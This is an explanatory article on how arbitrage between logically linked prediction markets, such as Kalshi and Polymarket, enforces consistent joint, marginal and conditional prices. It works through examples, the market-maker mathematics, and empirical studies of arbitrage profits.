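# Arbitrage between linked prediction markets, and what consistent prices reveal about joint and single events

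## What are linked prediction markets and joint outcomes?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to how a future event turns out, such as an election, a central bank's decision, or a film's opening weekend. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Issues In Information Market Design*, defines these markets by their main purpose, which is to gather information, because people who know something reveal it when they trade on it. Ordinary financial markets exist mainly to raise money or shift risk, and betting shops exist mainly to entertain. Three of the best-known prediction market sites today are Kalshi, a US exchange; Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency; and Manifold, which uses play money.

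Many prediction markets are linked, meaning that the result of one limits or settles the result of another. For example, if inspectors find weapons by the end of May, they have also found them by the end of June, and a candidate who wins a presidential election has almost always won a party's nomination first. The prices of linked markets should therefore be consistent with each other. Working out exactly what prices are consistent requires looking at joint outcomes. A joint outcome is one full combination of results across several events, such as "the party wins state A and loses state B".

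### A contract and its price

The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call this a winner-take-all contract in *Prediction Markets*, an early survey of the field. Suppose a contract on a party winning state A sells for $0.50. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain $0.10 on average by buying it, and one who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain $0.10 by selling it. Selling is equivalent to buying a contract that pays $1 if the party loses the state. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until buying and selling balance. Traders and onlookers therefore read a price of $0.50 as a probability of 50%.

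The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave conditions under which the price equals traders' average belief, and showed that for a broad class of models it usually stays close even when those conditions fail. How close depends mostly on how widely beliefs differ and how much traders dislike risk. Fees, risk aversion and bias can all make the price a poor estimate of the probability, most visibly for unlikely events. In July 2003, traders on the exchange Tradesports were bidding $5 and asking $8 for a contract that paid $100 if the S&P 500 share index ended the year below 600, while option prices in Chicago implied a value of about $1.

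### Order books and market makers

Most prediction markets match buyers and sellers through an order book. Buyers post bids, the most they will pay, and sellers post asks, the least they will accept. The exchange carries out a trade when a bid meets an ask. If the highest bid is $0.48 and the lowest ask is $0.52, a trader can buy immediately at $0.52 or sell immediately at $0.48, so "the price" is a small range.

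An order book needs two people who want opposite sides of the same contract at about the same time. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers an event on which only one person has any information, while all the other traders are aware of their own ignorance. Nobody sensible will take the other side of that person's trade, since only the person with the advantage is eager to trade. No trade happens, so the market price doesn't reflect what that person knows. Hanson named this the thin market problem. It matters a great deal for combinations of events, because there are so many of them and few people have a view on any particular one.

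A market maker is a dealer or an algorithm that always quotes a price at which it will trade, so one informed person is enough to move the price. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market on films, runs an automated market maker for each of its contracts. A market maker tends to lose money to people who know more than its current price reflects, and a sponsor who wants the information has to cover the loss.

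### Two states, four contracts

Suppose a party is contesting two states, A and B. It may win both, only A, only B, or neither. A contract trades on each of these joint outcomes, at $0.42 for both, $0.08 for only A, $0.08 for only B, and $0.42 for neither.

Exactly one of the four joint outcomes must happen, which makes them a complete outcome space. Anyone who buys one of each contract therefore receives exactly $1, whatever the vote results. The four prices here add up to $1.00, as they should.

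| | Wins B | Loses B | Total: marginal for A | Chance of winning B, given this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins A** | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 |
| **Loses A** | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.16 |
| **Total: marginal for B** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The four cells in the middle are joint probabilities. Each is the chance of one full combination.

The totals are marginal probabilities, meaning the chance of one event regardless of the other. A contract on "the party wins A" would pay if the party won both states or only A. Holding it is therefore the same as holding the two joint contracts for those cases, so it should cost 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50. Adding the first column gives 0.50 for state B.

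The last column holds conditional probabilities: the chance of one event given that another has happened. The rule is to divide the joint probability by the marginal probability of the condition,

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A).

Before any votes are counted, the party has a 50% chance of winning state B. News that it has won state A raises that chance to 84%, and news that it has lost A lowers it to 16%. These figures all come from the joint prices. If the two states were independent, like two coin tosses, each of the four contracts would sell for $0.25. Both marginals would still be 0.50, but the result in A would not change the party's chance in B.

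Election results in real states are correlated, as they are in the table. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, combined polls, economic data and prediction market prices for the 2024 US presidential election and found that two common factors drove the vast majority of the variation in voters' preferences. They warn that ignoring the resulting correlations between states can bias a forecast.

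### Betting on a condition

A trader can bet on the conditional probability using existing contracts. Suppose a trader thinks the party has a 90% chance of winning B if it wins A, rather than 84%, but has no opinion on who wins A. This trader buys one "both" contract for $0.42 and sells 0.84 of a "wins A" contract for 0.84 × $0.50 = $0.42, so the pair costs nothing to set up.

- If the party loses A, neither contract pays, and the trader neither gains nor loses.
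- If it wins both states, the trader collects $1 and owes $0.84, a gain of $0.16.
- If it wins A and loses B, the trader collects nothing and owes $0.84.

By the trader's own estimate, the trade gains an average of six cents when the party wins A (0.9 × $0.16 − 0.1 × $0.84). Hanson describes the same exchange in general form and explains that it works because both contracts pay only if the condition holds, so the trader takes no risk on the condition itself.

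Some markets sell conditional bets directly, refunding the purchase price if the condition fails. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe two such contracts that a market could have offered in 2002. One would pay the future oil price if Saddam Hussein lost power within a year, and the other would pay it if he stayed in power. The difference between the two contracts' prices would be the traders' estimate of how much the oil price would differ between the two cases.

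The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, listed linked contracts before the 2004 presidential election. One paid a cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote that the Democrats won, but only if John Kerry was their nominee. Another paid the same way on the Republican share against Kerry. Since the two shares add up to 100%, the pair paid $1 if Kerry became the nominee and nothing, with no refund, if he didn't. Their prices were $0.344 and $0.342, which implied a 68.6% chance that Kerry would be nominated. Dividing $0.344 by $0.686 gave him an expected vote share of 50.1% if nominated. For John Edwards, the same arithmetic gave a 14.8% chance of nomination but an expected vote share of 55.4% if nominated.

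Wolfers and Zitzewitz caution against concluding from these prices that the Democrats should have nominated Edwards, because a conditional price, like any correlation, does not establish causation. Edwards might have won the nomination mainly in scenarios where his campaign was going unusually well, and delegates could not infer from a high vote share in those scenarios how he would have done if they had simply picked him.

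Large exchanges now list linked markets of this sort. Ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, Kalshi ran one market on control of the House, another on control of the Senate, and a third, the "balance of power" market, on the combinations. It reported the Democrats at 84% to control the House and 51% to control the Senate. Oddpool's price-comparison page *Balance of Power 2026 Midterms* later listed Kalshi's prices for the four combinations as 61 cents for a Democratic sweep, 31 for a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, 11 for a Republican sweep and 0.9 for a Republican House with a Democratic Senate.

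By the same calculation as in the table, those prices put the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate at about 66% if they took the House (61 ÷ 92) and about 8% if they did not (0.9 ÷ 11.9). The four prices add up to $1.04, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. Polymarket's quotes for the same combinations, plus a small amount for "other", added up to $1.02. The gap between bids and asks can by itself account for a few cents over $1.

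### Where the idea came from

Economists had the idea of a complete outcome space well before anyone ran a prediction market on one. In the 1950s and 1960s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu treated the same good in two different states of the world as two different goods, so a ton of wheat after a drought had a separate price from a ton of wheat after a good harvest. The simplest such good is a state-contingent claim, which pays one unit of money in one state of the world and nothing in any other. If there is a claim for every state, a person can build any bet or insurance policy by adding up claims, just as "wins A" is the sum of two joint contracts. Economists call such a market complete. Real markets are far from complete, if only because there are so many states.

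The number of joint outcomes is the practical difficulty for prediction markets too. Two yes-or-no events have four joint outcomes, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. No exchange could find buyers and sellers for a billion order books. Hanson observes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that simple prediction markets need a separate market, with several traders, for each number they forecast.

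In 2003, Hanson proposed having one market cover the whole space instead, so that a few traders could look after all of it. The goal was "a single complete consistent probability distribution" over every combination. Anyone could change any part of it at any time. In such a combinatorial market, people trade on combinations of events and on one event given another, and all prices come from one joint distribution. Hanson's design relied on an automated market maker, the best-known version of which is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Hanson hoped that someone who knew war was likely if a country's economy shrank, but knew nothing about whether it would shrink, would have a place to share that knowledge and a reason to do so.

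DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, came close to trying it that same year. Net Exchange, a San Diego company, designed a Policy Analysis Market under contract with the agency, and Polk, Hanson and colleagues expected live trading to begin in September 2003. Traders could have bet on combinations of events, such as an economic event in the Middle East and a political one. The planners wanted to learn how people saw the connections between events as well as the events themselves. Press reports in July set off an outcry over "terrorism futures", and the Pentagon dropped the project before the market opened.

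More recent work adds new markets around those people already trade. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up markets on combinations of swing states, electoral vote counts and the overall winner. In *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* (2026), Bailey explains that such derivative markets should be interesting in their own right and easy to settle from the results of the underlying markets, so that traders can safely arbitrage between them. Bailey's earlier post, *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), applies a four-contract set like the one in the table to decisions, replacing state A with the choice and state B with a good or bad result.

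Arbitrage is a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. If the four contracts on states A and B cost $0.95 together, anyone could buy all four and be sure of a five-cent profit. Prices are consistent when a single probability distribution over the joint outcomes could produce all of them, and then no such trade exists. Bailey's idea is that traders seeking these profits will spread opinions from one market to the next. How far opinions can spread this way depends on what arbitrage forces linked prices to do, and on what single-event prices can't reveal about how the events are related, even when those prices all agree with each other.

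## How does a trader profit when linked prices disagree?

The simplest arbitrage, buying a complete set of contracts for less than $1, needs only one market. Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues estimate in *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions* that traders on Polymarket made about $40 million in a year from this and related trades. Their example is an election market with contracts on Trump, Biden and any other candidate. If these are priced at $0.40, $0.35 and $0.20, the set costs $0.95 and pays $1 whoever wins.

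If the prices add up to more than $1, the trader sells the set. At $0.45, $0.40 and $0.20, a seller collects $1.05 now and owes $1 later. A trader with no contracts to sell can get the same result by buying "No" contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. With no gap between bids and asks, the three No contracts cost $0.55, $0.60 and $0.80, or $1.95 total. Two of the three events won't happen, so they pay $2.

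*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) gives the general rule that, in a market with n outcomes, a full set of Yes contracts pays $1 and a full set of No contracts pays n − 1 dollars. The paper also describes a Polymarket swap that returns cash to traders before the event is settled. In a three-outcome market, No contracts on two outcomes pay $1 in total if either of those two happens and $2 if the third does, the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes on the third. Polymarket lets traders swap the two No contracts for the cash and the Yes. It doesn't offer the reverse swap, and a trader who has bought a full Yes set must normally wait for the result.

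Kalshi's four quotes for control of Congress added up to $1.04. Selling all four contracts guaranteed a profit only if their bids also added up to more than $1, because a seller receives the bid.

### One event in two markets

Two markets can each have internally consistent prices and still disagree with each other. The prices of the four joint contracts on states A and B add up to $1 and imply a 50% chance that the party wins A. Suppose a separate market on state A trades at $0.55 for Yes and $0.45 for No, which also add up to $1.

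The trader buys A where it is cheap, through the two joint contracts that include it, and bets against A where it is dear.

| Outcome | "Both" (cost $0.42) | "Only A" (cost $0.08) | "No" on A (cost $0.45) | Total paid (cost $0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins both | $1 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Wins only A | 0 | $1 | 0 | $1 |
| Wins only B | 0 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| Wins neither | 0 | 0 | $1 | $1 |

The trader makes five cents in every row and needs no opinion about the election. If the price in the separate market had been too low, at $0.45, the trader would have bought Yes there, plus "only B" and "neither" for a combined $0.50, again spending $0.95 to collect $1.

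Markets can also be linked because one event implies another. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) uses two contracts on the 2028 US presidential election, one on a Republican winning and one on J.D. Vance winning. Suppose the Republican contract costs $0.45 and the Vance contract costs $0.50. These prices are inconsistent because a Vance win would also be a Republican win. A trader can buy Yes on the Republicans for $0.45 and No on Vance for $0.50, a total of $0.95. The pair pays $1 if Vance or a Democrat wins, and $2 if another Republican wins, because both contracts then pay.

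### Adding a conditional contract

An arbitrage can also include a refundable conditional contract, which *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* refers to as a "called-off" bet. Suppose "wins A" now costs $0.50 in every market, and a contract on "wins B, if it wins A" sells for $0.75. The joint prices put that chance at 84%, so the conditional contract looks cheap. Buying it alone is still a gamble, because the party might win A and lose B. The trader can remove the risk with two more trades:

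- buy the conditional contract for $0.75;
- buy 0.75 of a "wins A" contract for $0.375;
- sell one "both" contract for $0.42.

The three trades cost $0.705 altogether.

| Outcome | Conditional contract | 0.75 of "wins A" | "Both", sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins both | $1 | $0.75 | −$1 | $0.75 |
| Wins only A | 0 | $0.75 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Loses A | $0.75 refund | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |

The profit is 4.5 cents in every case. In general, it equals the price of "both" minus the conditional price times the price of A (here 0.42 − 0.75 × 0.50). If that difference is negative, the trader reverses every trade. The profit disappears only when P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A), so traders seeking this arbitrage push prices towards this rule for conditional probability.

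### The Dutch book

Philosophers worked out the same arithmetic for one person's beliefs long before anyone applied it to prediction markets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, apparently independently, imagined a person who must name a price for every bet and then take whichever side an opponent chooses. If the prices break the laws of probability, the opponent can put together a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes the person lose whatever happens. The argument concludes that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey those laws.

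In a prediction market, the arbitrageur makes a Dutch book against the other traders as a group, none of whom has to be irrational. One crowd may think 55% is right for state A while another thinks 50%, and each view is sensible on its own.

*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a set of trades is an arbitrage exactly when a matching inequality holds for every possible assignment of probabilities. The proof covers bets on any logical combination of events. For the Vance trade, the inequality is P(a Republican wins) + P(Vance does not win) ≥ 1. It holds whatever anyone believes about 2028, so the two contracts together should never sell for less than $1.

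### A test for any set of prices

So far each trade has relied on somebody noticing a particular link. A general test starts by listing, for each possible outcome, what every contract pays. With two contracts the lists fit on a graph. Let the first be "wins both" and the second "wins A":

- if the party wins both states, they pay (1, 1);
- if it wins only A, they pay (0, 1);
- if it loses A, they pay (0, 0).

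These three points are the corners of a triangle. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights work as probabilities because they are never negative and add up to 1. For example, prices of $0.42 for "both" and $0.50 for "wins A" are the average of the corners with weights 0.42, 0.08 and 0.50. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all such weighted averages. Prices are free of arbitrage exactly when they lie in the convex hull of the payoff lists.

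One half of the proof is short. If prices are a weighted average of the payoffs, then any set of trades costs the same weighted average of what it pays. An average can't be smaller than every number in it, so no set of trades can cost less than it pays in every outcome.

Now suppose "both" costs $0.50 and "wins A" costs $0.45. This point lies outside the triangle, across the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two contracts cost the same. Inside the triangle "wins A" costs more, so the trader buys "wins A" and sells "both", collecting five cents now. The pair later pays $0, $1 and $0 at the three corners, so the trader never loses money.

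This works for any number of contracts. A straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, can always separate a convex shape from a point outside it. The coefficients in its equation give the number of each contract to buy or, if negative, to sell. Since every payoff list is on one side and the price is on the other, the portfolio costs less than it pays in every outcome. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, proves this under the title "arbitrage is separation", assuming the trader can buy and sell the required amounts at the quoted prices.

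The first linked trade fits the same pattern, with five contracts. The four joint prices fix the weights at 0.42, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.42, so "wins A" must cost $0.50 for the prices to lie in the hull. At $0.55, they lie outside it. To form the separating portfolio, the trader buys "both" and "only A" for a total of $0.50 and sells "wins A" for $0.55. The trader keeps the five-cent difference, because the portfolio's payoff is zero in all four outcomes.

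Prices exactly on the edge pass the test because arbitrage here means a guaranteed profit. If "only B" costs nothing, a trader who takes it can't lose but isn't certain to gain. Fees widen the set of prices that allow no arbitrage. Cotton shows that a fee per contract at least as large as the worst overshoot removes the arbitrage. A fee of two cents per contract would turn the five-cent profit in the first table into a one-cent loss.

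### Finding the trade by computer

When there are few outcomes, a trader can find the trade with linear programming, a standard method for making one quantity as large as possible under constraints that contain only sums and multiples of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the guaranteed profit and how many of each contract to buy or sell. For each outcome, the payoff minus the cost of the trade must be at least the guaranteed profit. The program also needs a limit on the size of the trade, because at fixed prices a trader could double any sure profit by doubling the trade. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the prices are consistent.

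The method fails when there are too many outcomes to list. Yahoo ran a play-money market on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have 2⁶³ possible outcomes, about nine quintillion. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) replaces the list of outcomes with a short set of rules. In its smaller example, seven contracts cover the number of games Duke wins, from zero to six, and another seven do the same for Cornell. Three rules describe all 45 possible combinations: exactly one Duke contract pays, exactly one Cornell contract pays, and at most one of the teams wins five or more games, because they would meet in the fifth round if both got that far.

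A trader can use the third rule to find pricing errors that can't be detected from either team's market alone. Suppose the Duke contracts for five and six wins cost $0.60 together and the matching Cornell contracts cost $0.45. A trader who sells all four collects $1.05 and will owe at most $1.

An integer program is a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1 for whether each contract pays. Kroer and colleagues use one to search for bad outcomes:

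1. The algorithm works out the best trade against a short list of outcomes.
2. The integer program searches everything the rules permit for the outcome in which that trade pays least.
3. The algorithm adds that outcome to the list and starts again, until even the worst outcome leaves a profit close enough to the maximum.

The short list grows by only one outcome per round, so the algorithm never has to go through all the quintillions of possible outcomes. Each search can still take a very long time in the worst case. With a 30-minute limit, the algorithm first completed a run on the tournament data only after 45 of the 63 games had been settled.

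### How much the trade can earn

When a trader buys from a market maker, each purchase moves the prices, and the profit on each additional set shrinks until the prices agree. Kroer and colleagues proved that the largest guaranteed profit equals a measure of the distance from the current prices to the nearest consistent ones. The trader earns it by trading until prices reach that point, a step called projection. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) had already proved in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that a trader can guarantee at least this much.

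The distance depends on the formula that the market maker uses to set prices. For the LMSR, it is

D = b × Σ μᵢ ln(μᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where p stands for the current prices, μ for the new ones, and b for the market's liquidity, which sets how many contracts it takes to move a price. The sum runs over the outcomes.

This distance equals the profit because D is also the most that a trader who believes μ can expect to earn. A profit that is certain in every outcome is also an expected profit under every consistent belief, so it can't exceed the most that a trader whose belief is closest to current prices can expect to earn. Kroer and colleagues show that moving prices to that belief earns at least the full distance in every outcome.

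In the example of states A and B, suppose one LMSR market maker runs the joint contracts and another runs the separate market on A, both with b = 100. Minimizing the sum of the two distances gives a price for A of about $0.525 in both markets, halfway between $0.50 and $0.55, and a total distance of $0.25. The trader buys about ten of each of the three contracts in the first table, pays $9.78 and collects $10.03. The first set of three earns nearly five cents, and the last earns almost nothing.

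Other traders pay for the arbitrage profit. Abernethy and colleagues show that if a market maker opens at consistent prices, letting traders make them inconsistent doesn't raise the market maker's maximum loss. Whoever made the prices inconsistent overpaid, and a different purchase would have left that person better off in every outcome.

### Building links on purpose

Bolton Bailey has proposed two more designs for linking markets. *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* describes one with a contract for every combination of Democratic nominee, Republican nominee and winning party. If the two parties have m and n candidates, the number of contracts is proportional to m × n. For example, ten candidates in each party make 200 contracts if only those two parties can win.

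A trader can add up these contracts to reproduce each of the usual markets. "Newsom is the Democratic nominee", for example, is the sum of the 20 contracts that pair Gavin Newsom with each possible opponent and each winning party. If the total price of those contracts differs from the price in the ordinary nomination market, the trader buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. The same contracts give head-to-head odds. If "Newsom against Vance, Democrats win" costs $0.06 and "Newsom against Vance, Republicans win" costs $0.04, the prices imply that Newsom has a 60% chance in that race. A trader can compare this with a conditional market on the same matchup. Bailey thinks such numbers would help primary voters pick a candidate who can win.

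Some of these links are only close to arbitrage, because a party can replace its nominee and someone else can become president. Bailey suggests a larger version that also names the eventual winner. The number of contracts would then grow in proportion to m × n × (m + n), or about 2,000 for ten candidates on each side. More contracts need more money, and Bailey hopes that much of it would come from people betting against replacements. Another Manifold user, EvanDaniel, suggested a simpler option, in which each likely pair of nominees has a market with three outcomes, such as "Vance beats Newsom", "Newsom beats Vance" and "other". EvanDaniel thought that one of their own existing markets might cover too much at once, but added that an automated trader could handle it fairly easily and was pricing the links between simple and complex bets.

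The second design covers Google's share price, Nvidia's share price and the ratio of Nvidia's to Google's. On logarithmic scales the ratio becomes a difference, so if Google's price runs along the horizontal axis and Nvidia's along the vertical one, every fixed ratio is a diagonal line. Horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines cut the chart into triangles, and Bailey proposes one contract for each triangle. Ten price bands on each axis make 100 squares, and a diagonal splits each square into two triangles, which gives 200 contracts.

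Few people would want a contract on a single triangle, but contracts on several triangles can be combined into a bet on any of the three quantities. For example, buying the contracts on all the triangles above a horizontal line is a bet that Nvidia finishes above a certain price. Traders can then compare the total price of those contracts with the price in an ordinary market on the same question.

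Even without the triangles, the three quantities constrain one another. Suppose three ordinary markets use matching cutoffs, such as $200 for Nvidia, $200 for Google and 1 for the ratio of Nvidia's price to Google's. A trader buys "Nvidia finishes at or below $200", "Google finishes at or above $200" and "the ratio finishes above 1". At least one of these contracts must pay $1, because if Nvidia finishes above $200 and Google finishes below it, the ratio is above 1. If the contracts cost $0.35, $0.30 and $0.30, the trader spends $0.95 and makes at least five cents.

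Bailey points out that the same chart works for any quantities that add or multiply in this way, such as the time until a technology arrives, which is the time until an earlier milestone plus the time from that milestone to the technology. It remains an open problem how to extend the design to more than two dimensions and what to do when traders want the lines in different places. Dividing the chart into smaller regions would spread the available money over more contracts.

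### What the trade passes on

Abernethy and colleagues argue that running separate markets on related events wastes information, because a bet in one doesn't automatically change the prices in the others. Arbitrage connects these markets. In the LMSR example, the trader bought equal numbers of "both" and "only A", which raised the two prices in proportion. The party's chance of winning B if it wins A therefore stayed at 84%, and its chance if it loses A stayed at 16%. With A now at 52.5%, the joint prices put B at 51.7%, up from 50%, although nobody had bet on B by itself. If a separate market on B still trades at $0.50, a trader can profit there too, and that trade moves a third market's price to reflect the opinion about A.

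This chain depends on the joint contracts. If people could trade only on A at $0.55 and on B at $0.50, the two prices would be consistent, so there would be no arbitrage to carry a price change from one market to the other.

Kroer and colleagues tested how these links affect forecasts by replaying about 88,000 trades from Yahoo's basketball market. They compared separate markets, a version that removed some arbitrage through simple constraints, and their own version, which tried to remove all of it. Once their version began making complete runs, its forecasts of individual quantities, such as a team's number of wins, were more accurate than the partial version's by a median of 38%. Both linked versions also depended much less on the choice of liquidity than the separate markets did, because the links helped correct bad bets. All three versions replayed the same trades from a play-money market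 with its own prices, so the result doesn't show how traders would have behaved in each.

The trade brings the two markets' prices together, and the price in the market with less liquidity moves more. If the joint market in the example had nine times the liquidity of the separate market, the prices would meet at $0.505. If the ratio were reversed, they would meet at about $0.545. Cotton derives a similar result for dealers that use a simpler pricing formula, where combining several dealers gives an average of their quotes, weighted by liquidity.

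The arbitrageur earns the same amount whether or not the $0.55 price was a good estimate, and so has no reason to find out. The price may have come from people who had seen a new poll, or from one careless large order. If the buyers were informed, arbitrage against a deep joint market pushes a good estimate down, at least until they buy again. If the order was careless, the same trades correct a mistake.

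Researchers can measure which market tends to move first. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket and Betfair, a betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of "information shares", a standard estimate of how much each venue contributes to movements in the common price. Polymarket led in prices sampled every five minutes, and Betfair led in hourly prices. Traders may have good reason to follow a leading market, but the measure compares prices with each other and not with the election result, so a market can lead the rest towards a wrong forecast.

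## How often do linked markets disagree in practice?

Prices in linked markets are often inconsistent, but most of the gaps that researchers have measured were brief, small or slow to pay out. Much of the recent evidence comes from Polymarket, because it settles trades on a blockchain that anyone can read. Estimates of the profit from arbitrage range from $560 to $40 million. This range reflects differences in what each team counted more than differences in how well the markets worked.

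### A search across 255,000 contracts

Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest search, in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*. They used the exchange's contract data and the wording of its settlement rules to find 1.9 million logical relations, such as "if this contract pays, that one must pay too", covering more than 255,000 contracts. They then looked for prices outside the convex hull, the test described in the previous section, and used integer programming to find the best trade for exploiting each contradiction.

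To estimate how much a trader could have earned from the contradictions, the team replayed Polymarket's order books and simulated a trader who took everything on offer whenever an arbitrage appeared, held the contracts until they settled, and put the money into the next trade. On the trades that had settled, the simulated trader earned 3.5% a week after fees and the bid-ask spread. At that rate, money grows about sixfold in a year.

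A real trader would have earned less than the simulated one, which got the full quoted quantity every time. Real traders compete for the same quotes, and a sum growing that fast would soon exceed what the order books offered. Still, the contradictions were larger than trading costs. They lasted longer, and fewer traders acted on them, when the relation was harder to find or the trade was harder to carry out.

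### Contracts on a single event

Gebele and colleagues studied a simpler link, between contracts on the possible outcomes of one event when exactly one outcome must happen. They sampled hours of Polymarket order-book data between April 14 and May 19, 2026. After every quote change, they calculated what a trader would pay and receive, allowing for fees and the quantity on offer at each price. They found 2,098 episodes in which the Yes contracts were too cheap compared with the No contracts, and 36 in which the No contracts were too cheap.

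Polymarket's one-way swap probably explains much of the imbalance, because a trader can profit from cheap No contracts within seconds but usually has to wait for the result to profit from cheap Yes contracts. Before late 2022, Polymarket had no swap and used an automated market maker, and gaps were about equally common on both sides. But the two periods also differ in trading volume and in how the market worked, so the comparison can't prove that the swap caused the imbalance.

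Some gaps closed within seconds, while others lasted nearly the whole sampled hour. Of the 624 episodes in the researchers' analysis of duration, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the rest, the median duration was 16 seconds for cheap Yes contracts and 8 seconds for cheap No contracts, though there were only five of the latter.

To estimate profits, the team used a larger dataset of about 259 million trades in 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025. Traders made an estimated $1.12 million, about 97% of it from the swap and only $32,000 from buying complete sets and holding them. Gaps were therefore rarest on the side where traders made most of their money. Traders close a gap quickly when doing so is very profitable, so the number of gaps left open is a poor measure of how much arbitrage takes place.

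Competition seems to have made arbitrage less profitable. The median profit on a swap fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about eight cents by early 2026, although changes in the mix of markets may explain some of the fall. Ten addresses took about three quarters of the swap profits.

### Winning, and winning by two

Basketball games are a good test of links between separate markets because each game has many contracts with an obvious logical order. For every NBA game, Polymarket lists a "moneyline" contract on which team wins and "spread" contracts on whether a team wins by more than a set margin. A team that wins by more than the margin has also won the game, so a spread contract should never cost more than the moneyline contract on the same team.

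When the spread contract on the favorite costs more than the moneyline contract, a trader can make the same kind of trade as with Vance and the Republicans, buying the favorite's moneyline contract and the opposite side of the spread. The pair pays $2 if the favorite wins by exactly one point and $1 otherwise.

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for this trade in 173 games played in February and early March 2026. In 8.59 million combined states of the two order books, they found 290 episodes a trader could have used. All but 11 came during play, mostly in the final minutes, when one basket can change the odds sharply and one market adjusts before the other. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%. Even during play, the two markets' prices were inconsistent only 0.18% of the time.

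The $2 payout never occurred, and a trader who caught all 290 episodes and put up to $100 into each would have made $560, or about $3 a game. In 77% of the episodes, the best quotes covered less than $100 of trades, with an average size of about 15 contracts.

The researchers collected each market's quotes only every four to five seconds, so they missed shorter gaps. They also ignored orders behind the best bid and ask. Both choices lower the measured count or profit, but even several times the measured profit would be small compared with the $251 million that people traded on the moneyline contracts in the same data.

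### Thirteen pairs from the 2024 election

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) covered everything that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. It found $40 million in arbitrage profit, nearly all of it from within single markets. Traders made about $10.6 million from the Yes and No contracts on the same outcome, and $29 million from sets of contracts on different outcomes of one event. They made about $95,000 from arbitrage between separate markets, roughly a quarter of one percent of the total.

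To find those links, the team gave a language model the questions from two markets and asked it to list every combination of answers that could occur. If some combinations are impossible, the markets are dependent. The 305 markets on the November 2024 US elections formed 46,360 pairs. The model marked 1,576 of these as dependent, an automated check cut them to 374, and the team's manual review left 13. Many of the rejected pairs had a real but looser connection, such as one market on a swing state and another on the presidency. Outside the elections, the team checked 2,267 pairs and found none that met its definition of dependence.

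Saguillo and colleagues count 11 pairs of linked markets that offered arbitrage at some point and four that traders exploited. The most profitable pair, at about $60,000, linked a market on the size of the Republican winning margin with one on which parties would control the presidency, House and Senate. One pair's prices were inconsistent 6,630 times, but the typical pair's were inconsistent only about eight times. These gaps mostly appeared when few people were trading, and the largest possible profit on each averaged about $100.

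The strict definition counted two markets as linked only if a group of outcomes in one matched a group in the other exactly, so that one group contained the winner whenever the other did. A one-way link, such as from "Vance wins" to "a Republican wins", did not count, and neither would the basketball trades. Shi and colleagues counted logical relations much more broadly, which helps explain why they found 1.9 million relations while the other team found 13 linked pairs.

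### Why the totals are so far apart

| Researchers | Links they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Logical relations among 255,000 contracts | 3.5% a week for a simulated trader |
| Gebele and colleagues | Outcomes of one event | $1.12 million in estimated profit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Winner and winning margin in 173 NBA games | $560, with at most $100 per trade |
| Saguillo and colleagues | Yes and No on one outcome; outcomes of one event; pairs of election markets | $10.6 million; $29 million; $95,000 |

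The $29 million and $1.12 million figures are the hardest to reconcile, because both measure what traders made from the outcomes of a single event on the same exchange. The gap widens when the dates match. For the year that Saguillo's team had studied, Gebele and colleagues counted $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29 million.

They attribute the difference to what each team counted as arbitrage. Saguillo's team treated all of one account's purchases within about an hour as a single trade. Gebele's team required a trader to buy the No contracts within about ten seconds before a swap, or to complete a full set within ten minutes.

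Ordinary trading can look like arbitrage within an hour. Suppose someone buys Yes at $0.40, sees the price rise to $0.55 within 40 minutes, and buys No at $0.45 to lock in the gain. The two contracts cost $0.85 together and pay $1, as in an arbitrage, but the trader risked a loss for those 40 minutes. A dealer who posts bids on both sides and waits for people to accept them leaves a similar record. Saguillo's team also allowed for traders leaving out very unlikely outcomes and estimated the cost of those outcomes, but a trader who skips an outcome can lose the whole stake if it happens.

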